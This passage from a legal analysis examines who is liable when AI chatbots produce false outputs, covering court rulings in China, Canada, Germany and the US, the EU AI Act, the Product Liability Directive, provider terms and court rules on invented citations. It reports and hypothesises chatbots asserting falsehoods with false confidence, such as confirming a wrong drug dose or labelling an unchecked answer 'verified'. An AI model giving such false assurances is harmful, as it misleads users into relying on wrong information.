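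The remaining issue was the false information about the campus. The court classified the chatbot's output as a service, so Liang had to prove fault. If the output had counted as a product, Liang might not have had to. The court reasoned that generative AI has no standardised, stable quality that an inspector could measure, and that strict liability would burden providers and slow innovation.

To decide what due care required, the court drew on China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, the country's main rules for chatbots. It set out three duties for the provider:

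- **Illegal content:** The provider must review outputs strictly for toxic, harmful and illegal material. For merely inaccurate material, Article 4(5) of the Measures requires effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability, but not a guarantee that every answer is right.
- **Warnings:** The provider must tell users prominently that a machine wrote the content and that it may be wrong. Professional questions that affect someone's safety or property need a clear warning at the right moment.
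- **Technical care:** The provider must use the industry's standard methods and make the service about as reliable as the market average. Services in areas such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

The court found no fault on the part of the company, which had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. The company had also completed the required security filings and shown that it used several layers of safeguards.

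The duty of technical care is hard to reconcile with the reason for classifying the chatbot as a service, which is that nobody can measure the quality of a generative model. If that is true, it is hard to see how a court could tell whether a model is as good as the market average. Benchmarks like AA-Omniscience do measure part of a model's quality, which makes the duty workable but weakens the argument for the classification.

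Sixth Tone also reports that Liang had shown no actual harm, because the false information had not affected any later decision. The claim would therefore probably have failed even if the company had been careless. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, but it gives little indication of how the court would treat a hallucination that harmed someone.

### Chatbots on company websites

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer lost money after relying on a chatbot's false answer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada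 refused.

Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was accurate and another was not. The tribunal awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

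The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise made by its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and that this had cost him money. The Hangzhou court also required fault and harm, so the two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. An airline can also check its chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, whereas the provider of a general chatbot would have to check answers about every university in the country.

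A German appeal court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* describes how a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, falsely told visitors that its two managing directors were medical specialists. Aesthetify called this a regrettable technical oversight, according to the judgment on the website of Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that sued. But the company would not sign a binding undertaking to stop.

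The court in Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and treated its answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this ruling and the Canadian ruling in Moffatt as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. Unlike in Moffatt, the case did not require a customer who had lost money, because the consumer organisation sought an injunction rather than damages. The Hamm ruling was not final as of June 2026, and according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

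### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google had a better argument than Aesthetify that its AI's statements were not its own. Aesthetify's chatbot described the company itself, while Google's AI Overviews use other people's web pages to describe third parties.

In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche". The overview described the shop as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The system had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it linked to was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

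The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an order to stop Google from repeating the claims. LG München I (2026), which had also decided the GEMA case, granted most of it on 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26. German law allows such an order against whoever is responsible for an infringement, without proof of fault. But in 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine operator that merely helps people find other people's pages has to act only after someone points out an obvious infringement.

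Google relied on that protection, but the Munich court refused to extend it to AI Overviews. The overview had its own wording and structure, with a summary, warning signs and advice that came from none of the linked pages. Most importantly, it contained accusations that none of them made. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the accusations were Google's own statements.

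The 2018 ruling was also based on the idea that people need search engines to use the internet, and that an operator can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich court replied that people can manage with a list of links, and that Google could check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting anyone.

The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had not made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious infringements, a false statement that took some investigation to disprove could stay online.

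At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that checking the links would show that the overview had gone beyond its sources, but the extra accusations would still be Google's own. It also said that a speaker does not escape liability because a listener could have found out the truth, a principle German press law already applies to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. The overview made sense by itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

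This reasoning is persuasive for a search feature meant to save people from reading the pages. It would be less persuasive for an answer with a prominent warning, but the court did not have to decide that case. The court also left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains. The publishers had complained by letter, by email and through Google's online form, and a similar overview still appeared a week later.

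Google did win on two points. The publishers failed to stop a claim that they worked with a debt collector. According to PPC Land, the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. They also failed to stop a second statement because it did not appear in either overview. Google had to prove the more damaging factual claims, but it had not shown that it or its AI had reviewed them.

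The order is an interim injunction, a quick remedy that does not finally settle the dispute, and each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. Google told Reuters on 12 June that it planned to appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). In a statement to The Decoder, it repeated its rejected defence that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

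### Berlin, Hamburg and Aachen

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) took a very different view of the same feature and refused an interim injunction. A perfume distributor had objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's chatbot-like search) named and linked to cheap imitations of its brands when users asked about such imitations. The court described both features as merely "a new search result format". It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user would see that the AI was summarising other people's pages, and that Google did not control what those pages said.

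Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, favors the Berlin view as closer to how AI search works. The two courts disagree about how much influence Google has over the answers, but they were also applying different tests. The perfume distributor in Berlin had to show that Google was using the trademarks in its own advertising, and did not complain that the answers were false. A search engine can be responsible for a false accusation without advertising anything. The distributor also stated that its case did not depend on Google ignoring a complaint. The Berlin ruling therefore supports Google much less in a case like the one in Munich than the phrase "search result format" suggests.

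A Hamburg court had already applied the ordinary law on reputation to a chatbot in September 2025. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had falsely claimed that a German association received government funding, and the court held the operator liable for the publicly accessible statement (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*). This was also an interim order. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno cites it alongside the Munich and Hamm rulings and a Frankfurt decision as evidence that German courts are converging. But the list omits the Berlin case, and the Frankfurt court accepted only that a false overview could be unlawful. It dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

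A court in Aachen has since relied expressly on the Munich ruling. In August 2026 a doctor learned that AI Mode was attributing another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter in September did not change that. On 24 September the court prohibited three versions of the text (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). It also based its decision on the fact that Google had known about the error and refused to correct it. Like the Munich ruling, the Aachen order is interim.

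### Walters and Garcia

The leading American defamation case had the opposite outcome. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights organisation. One reply falsely stated that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the organisation's money. The actual complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

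In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the complaint and OpenAI had warned users that answers might be wrong. She also held that Walters had not shown negligence, since releasing a system known to make mistakes was not enough to prove it. Walters admitted that the reply had caused him no actual harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

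Walters v. OpenAI is good evidence that warnings help a provider, but it doesn't show that warnings alone are enough to avoid liability. Riehl, the only reader in the case, had seen the warnings and disbelieved the story. If he had believed it and cancelled a contract with Walters, the court would have faced a harder question. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

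Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, she sued the app's maker and Google, arguing among other things that the app was a defective product. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

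By that distinction, an invented campus would probably be an expression and not a defect. A button labelled "verify" that checked nothing might be a design defect, although no court in these cases had to decide that. At that early stage, Conway decided only whether the claims could go forward, not whether the app had caused Setzer's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never went to trial on whether a chatbot is a product. In the European Union, new product liability legislation classes software as a product.

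### What separates the outcomes

Four of the cases show how the facts combined:

| Case | Whose statement it was | Warning | Harm | Complaint to the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Not the provider's | Prominent | None shown | Not decisive | No compensation |
| Moffatt | The airline's | None that excused the airline | A lost discount | Not decisive | Compensation |
| Munich | Google's | None in the overview | Damage to reputation | Google did not correct the error | Interim order to stop |
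| Walters | Not decisive | Repeated | None | Walters made none | No compensation |

The remedy each plaintiff sought explains much of the pattern. The publishers in Munich sought only to stop Google from showing the overview, so they did not have to prove that Google was careless or that any reader had believed it. If they had sued for damages, German law would generally have required them to prove fault, as the Hangzhou court required in its case. Liang and Walters sought damages but could not show a loss.

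The subject of the statement matters too. If a chatbot on the university's own website had described the invented campus, and a student had paid for a train ticket to visit it, the case would look much more like Moffatt than Hangzhou. The university knows where its campuses are, and a student can reasonably expect its website to be right about them.

A warning is a stronger defence against a user who read it than against someone like the doctor in Aachen, who had never asked the AI anything and could not control who saw the result. A provider can credibly say that it could not have predicted one error among millions of answers, but not after the person concerned has reported the error. The Munich and Aachen courts both stressed this.

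Reporting an error to a chatbot may not notify the company that runs it. Liang repeatedly disputed what the chatbot said about the campus, but only in the chat window, where possibly no employee saw the objections. A provider that wants users to report errors needs a channel that leads to a person or to a reliable checking process.

### The legal value of a model's assurance

None of these courts treated a model's confidence as a reason to excuse the company behind it. The chatbot's insistence did not help Liang in the Hangzhou case either. A model's assurance therefore does not by itself give the user any extra right to compensation, even when it includes a promise to pay.

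A company may be held responsible for a chatbot's assurance if it adopts the assurance as its own. The Hangzhou court asked whether the provider had used the chatbot to communicate a decision it had already made, and found no evidence that it had. If a provider programmed its chatbot to offer 100,000 yuan for every mistake, the same reasoning would suggest that the promise was binding. Similarly, if a deployer labelled its chatbot's answers "verified", it could be more reasonable for customers to rely on them, and harder for the deployer to argue that it had cautioned customers against this in its general warnings.

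Assurances can therefore be a legal risk for the company that displays them. The Munich court treated the overview's confident "Yes" as part of the evidence that Google was making a statement of its own. If a provider trains its model to sound certain but warns in small print that it makes mistakes, a court may give more weight to the answer than to the warning.

The Aachen court put surprising trust in self-review. According to Pfitzer, it found that Google could easily have checked the claims about the doctor, because its own AI would have identified them as false if Google had shown it his objections. That may well have been true in his case, but the chatbot in Hangzhou maintained its claim about the campus after Liang objected. A model that accepted every objection would be no better, since a professor who did have a conviction could get an accurate answer removed by denying it. The check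 that the Munich court described, comparing the answer with the pages it came from, is safer because its result depends on the sources rather than on how readily the model changes its answer.

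## Duties of providers and deployers under European Union law

Courts usually decide who is responsible for a false output only after someone complains. The European Union's AI Act also sets duties in advance, and authorities can fine companies that neglect them. The new Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation when defective software injures them, even if nobody was careless. The AI Act allows a company to certify a whole system itself, but doesn't provide for a model to certify a single answer.

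### Who has which duties

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers, including providers outside the Union if people inside it use the output of their systems. The duties depend on what the provider offers.

The European Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces the separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation essentials*. None of these rules requires a model's answers to be true, but the provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. Under a voluntary code of practice, they assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and giving assurance about those risks, according to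 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

The Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring people's credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

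A provider of a high-risk system must identify the system's risks and keep reducing them while it is in use. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it and override it. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". According to activeMind.legal's *Article 15*, the provider must declare that level and how it was measured.

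An appropriate level of accuracy need not be perfect. If 95% were appropriate for a tool that sorts job applications, the tool could misjudge 500 of 10,000 applicants and still comply. An employer would know from the declared figure how often to expect mistakes, but not which applicants the tool had misjudged.

The accuracy rule for high-risk systems usually does not apply to general chatbots, because answering everyday questions is not a high-risk use. A provider would not break the rule if its chatbot invented a university campus, as in the Hangzhou case.

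Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties than providers, mostly about how they use the system. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. The German engineering association VDE notes that banks and insurers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using AI to score credit or price life and health insurance.

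### When a deployer becomes the provider

A company can acquire a provider's duties without developing anything. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended text, lists three ways:

- The company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
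- It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, in a way that makes it high-risk.

For example, a recruitment agency that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to show that the rankings were accurate enough, although it had not trained the model and might know little about how the model worked.

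The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give the agency access for testing. The provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, which it could do with one sentence in its terms.

Another part of Article 25 requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access the system's provider will get. It isn't obvious how the two rules fit together when the same company supplies the chatbot and the model. The Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

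A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the Commission uses a rough threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which the law firm Orrick discusses in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A company that fine-tunes a large model on its own documents will rarely come close to this threshold, so it will usually not become the provider of a new model. It could still become the provider of a high-risk system by using the model to rank applicants.

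### How a company certifies its own system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Annex VI of the Act, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, requires three checks:

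1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy.
3. It verifies that the system's design, development and later monitoring are consistent with the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and adds the CE marking also used on toys and electrical goods. It must keep the declaration for ten years. Authorities can demand the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Giving them misleading information is a separate offence.

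This procedure has all four parts of a certificate, whereas a model's opinion of its own answer usually has only the first two:

| Part | Provider's internal control | Model's verdict on its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This system meets the requirements | This answer is right |
| Standard | The AI Act | Whatever the user's question implies |
| Evidence | Technical documentation, including test results | Often none |
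| Accountable party | The provider | Nobody, unless a company adopts the verdict |

A provider's declaration and a model's certification of its own output cannot replace each other. The declaration covers thousands of outputs that nobody has seen yet, so it can be true even if the next answer is wrong. A provider could use a model's self-review as one of its safeguards, but would have to test how well it worked.

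Under internal control, no outsider has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale, and a provider that wants to launch has a reason to judge its own system leniently. The provider also has a lot of freedom in deciding what level of accuracy is "appropriate". Official European standards are meant to help with this, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply, according to the European Commission. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, but they were late, which helped delay the high-risk rules.

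A provider can decide that a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider then avoids the conformity assessment, but it must document its decision and register the system, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. AI in regulated products follows the product's assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other sensitive uses if internal control works badly.

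### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because the standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including marking of generated content by new systems |
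| 2 December 2026 | Marking for systems already on the market before August, and a ban on AI "nudification" and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

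The legal duty to certify a credit-scoring system is therefore still a year away, and the accuracy rule does not yet bind its provider.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without declaring its accuracy. Generative systems change often, so their providers may lose the exemption sooner, but it isn't clear how large an update has to be to end it.

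### Marking, labelling and the editor's exemption

The transparency duties apply to ordinary chatbots. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists some exceptions, including source code and standard editing. The mark shows that a machine produced the content but does not indicate whether the content is true.

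Deployers have a separate duty to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as health or politics. They can leave out the label if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

For the review to count, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, or an editor must have the power to change or reject it on grounds such as factual errors. Checking the spelling is not enough. A model's approval of its own article would not count either, however thorough its check, because the law requires human review.

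A local newspaper that uses a model to write about a hospital closure doesn't have to disclose this if an editor checks the facts and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for the article. If it publishes the text unread, it must label the article as AI-generated. The exemption gives readers an accountable publisher instead of a warning, which is reasonable if the editor is careful. However, it doesn't guarantee that the article is accurate, and readers can't see how much checking took place.

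Companies can sign a voluntary code on marking and labelling, which the Commission considers adequate. But signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026).

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It can therefore entitle a person who relied on a bad output to compensation, which a fine under the AI Act does not provide. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

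The directive applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Products already on the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive, and companies may dispute whether a major update turns an existing chatbot into a new product.

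The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has someone else develop it and sells it under its own name. Several other companies can also be liable:

- A company that makes a defective component, such as the model inside a chatbot, is liable if the component makes the whole product defective.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer.
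- If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable too.

A deployer that simply uses someone else's system is not on this list, so deployers and manufacturers only partly overlap. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

#### What counts as a defect

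A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider its instructions and labelling, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by showing that a newer model would have answered correctly.

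If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider whether it failed to do so. This factor is especially relevant to self-certification. A tool sold to catch dangerous prescriptions would be easier to challenge in court for approving one than a general chatbot would.

A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use. A warning still matters, because it affects how much safety people can expect, and a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

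#### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Chambers' *Defective by design* explains that proving these has been hard because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure. Under the directive, claimants who have shown that their case is plausible can therefore ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form, but must protect trade secrets.

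The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act may supply such rules for high-risk systems once its duties for those systems apply. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

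A further presumption applies to complicated products. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, they need only show that the element they can't prove is likely. Without this rule, a patient might have to explain the inner workings of a neural network that its own developers don't fully understand. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

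It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak for hallucinations in general, because they are well known, but it might work better for a rare fault that no existing test could reveal.

#### What damage it covers

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage:

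- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data not used for work

The directive covers financial losses that result from this damage, such as wages lost after an injury, but not purely financial losses. If a defective assistant deletes someone's family photos, the owner may have a claim under the directive, but a person who loses their savings by following its advice does not.

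### A chatbot that gives the wrong dose

Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines, built on another company's general-purpose model. A patient with arthritis asks how often to take methotrexate. The chatbot answers once a day, although the drug should be taken once a week. When the patient asks whether this is certain, the chatbot answers yes. The patient takes the drug daily and is in intensive care within two weeks.

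Because the company sells the chatbot for this purpose, it would almost certainly be a medical device, and device law would normally require an outside body to assess it. That would also make it high-risk under the AI Act, so internal control alone would not be enough. The Act's accuracy rule would not apply until August 2028, so until then the patient's lawyers would have to look for a broken safety rule in device law.

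The company could not easily avoid this by writing "not medical advice" in small print. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising and sales statements as well as its instructions. But if the patient had asked a general chatbot that nobody had marketed for medicine, the system would probably not be high-risk.

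Under the Product Liability Directive, the patient could claim against the chatbot company if it had put the chatbot on the market after the directive began to apply. The court could order the company to disclose its dosing tests and earlier complaints. If the patient proved that the chatbot was defective, the causal link would be fairly easy to prove, because daily methotrexate is well known to cause this kind of poisoning.

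The model's provider could also be liable if the model was defective and made the chatbot unsafe. It would have a defence if the fault lay in the chatbot company's design, such as an outdated dosing table that the model had to follow. The hospital would not count as a manufacturer merely for offering the chatbot, but the patient could sue it for negligence under national law if, for example, it had ignored earlier mistakes.

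The company's best argument would be that the wrong dose was information, not a product. Under the directive's preamble, information such as the content of e-books is not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make the Austrian newspaper Krone a defective product. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

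This argument seems weak for a dosing chatbot, because a newspaper prints the same words for everyone, whereas this software is meant to work out an answer for a particular patient and did so badly. The comparison with a newspaper is much closer for a general chatbot that repeats a wrong dose from a website, and the outcome of such a case is hard to predict.

The model's "yes" could slightly help the patient's claim. If the company designed the chatbot to reassure people who asked for confirmation, patients could reasonably expect more safety from it. But if the leaflet in the box clearly said "once a week", the court might reduce the compensation.

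### A financial assistant that only costs money

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that closing a savings account early is free. The customer closes it and loses €2,000 in charges. The chatbot had labelled its answer "verified" without accessing the account's terms.

This chatbot is probably not high-risk, because explaining an account is not on the list of sensitive uses. Its provider has to make sure that customers know they are talking to an AI. The accuracy rule doesn't apply, so the provider doesn't have to declare accuracy for the advice that cost the customer €2,000. If the bank used the same model to decide who got a loan, the rule would apply from December 2027. The provider would then have to declare the system's accuracy, but could certify the system by internal control.

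Because the loss is purely financial, the Product Liability Directive would not help, even if the software was plainly defective or the bank's own records showed the same mistake a hundred times.

The customer would have to rely on national law, such as a claim that the bank broke its contract or gave careless advice. The customer would have a good argument, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, because the answer was about the bank's own charges. But the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions would not apply to a claim based on carelessness. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it.

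## What users are expected to check

The leading AI providers use their contracts to make users responsible for checking outputs. Courts and some professions put a similar duty on people who sign or send AI-written work. Experiments suggest that people often miss errors in AI outputs, even in subjects they know well.

### Accuracy in providers' contracts

In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the company offers its services "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate. Users agree:

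- not to treat output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice
- to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate
- not to use output about a person for decisions that could seriously affect that person, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan

Users are also responsible for ensuring that the output is lawful. This is a lot to ask of someone who requests a song's lyrics and cannot know what the model memorised. The contract binds only OpenAI and the user, so it would not stop a songwriter from suing OpenAI, as GEMA did in Germany.

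OpenAI excludes compensation for indirect losses, such as lost profits. It caps its liability for other losses at $100 or the fees the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A subscriber who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, far less than the $5,000 penalty in Mata. The cap applies only as far as local law allows.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a business customer to evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose and to warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. If an airline built its website's chatbot on Claude, it would have to give passengers this warning. A tribunal might still hold the airline liable for a wrong answer about its own fares, as in Moffatt. The airline could then recover at most a year's fees from Anthropic, and possibly nothing.

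Users have a greater duty to check when a model acts for them. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf and require them to review the agents' actions and communications. Hospitals that buy ChatGPT for Healthcare must not let clinicians rely mainly on its output when making decisions about a patient.

### Copyright indemnities

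Both companies promise business customers more on copyright. They offer an indemnity, which covers the cost if someone else sues the customer because an output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic will defend the customer in court and pay the judgment or an approved settlement. Its indemnity also covers claims about its training data, and the cap of a year's fees doesn't apply.

OpenAI offers its indemnity to Enterprise customers and to those who build its models into their own software, but excludes test versions of its products. Neither company covers a customer who should have known that the output infringed someone's rights, and neither covers trademark claims over a customer's use of an output in business. OpenAI also withdraws the protection if the customer ignored or switched off a relevant filter or citation feature.

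The exclusions for edited output can conflict with the duty to check. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes. OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply where" the customer modified the output, with no requirement that the change caused the problem. On a literal reading of OpenAI's terms, a company that corrected a wrong date in a report could lose its protection against a claim over a copied paragraph elsewhere in it.

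These indemnities don't cover false statements, probably because a provider knows what it trained on and can filter for copies, but can't predict how much harm a factual error will do. For example, a wrong dose might be harmless in a novel but kill a patient in a hospital.

### The lawyer's signature

Lawyers already had a duty to check their work before generative AI. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied existing rules on competence, honesty and supervision to lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state regulators often draw on it. Its central point, as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, is that the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task".

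A lawyer who wants a model to summarise hundreds of contracts can first check a sample of its summaries against the contracts. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read every contract in full. The standard is stricter for work submitted to a court, where lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors before filing.

Some courts went further and required a certificate. In February 2026 Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) ordered anyone who used generative AI in a filing to disclose it. The signer also had to certify that they had independently verified the facts, authorities and citations, and that they accepted "full responsibility for the contents of this filing".

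Other Florida circuits had their own versions, so the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced them all with one rule, effective 15 June. Everyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The rule also covers people without a lawyer, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

Under the new Florida rule, signers vouch for the general merits of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but their promise about citations has no such qualification. A signer who honestly trusted a research tool would still have made a false statement if a cited case did not exist, although a judge could consider the honest mistake when choosing a penalty.

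New York also does not require a separate AI certificate. Since 1 June, lawyers there may use AI without disclosing it, but must "independently ensure" that their papers contain nothing fabricated, according to the New York Unified Court System (2026). Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that an advisory committee had argued that the certification was already "implicit in the act of signing the paper".

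A signature gives a lawyer a reason to look up each cited case, because a judge can fine or suspend the lawyer but not a model. The signature itself isn't evidence that a citation is real. Lawyers can also improve their position by admitting mistakes. Vaquill quotes federal appeal courts in two 2026 cases as saying that they would probably, or might, have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more open about their mistakes.

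### Rulings on invented citations

The threat of penalties has not stopped fake citations from reaching courts. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The list had 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. The list grew by about five cases a day, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

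Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About one in five of the 587 led to a professional sanction. Where the list gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000. These figures don't show how often lawyers who use AI file fake citations, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with AI or how many fakes went unnoticed.

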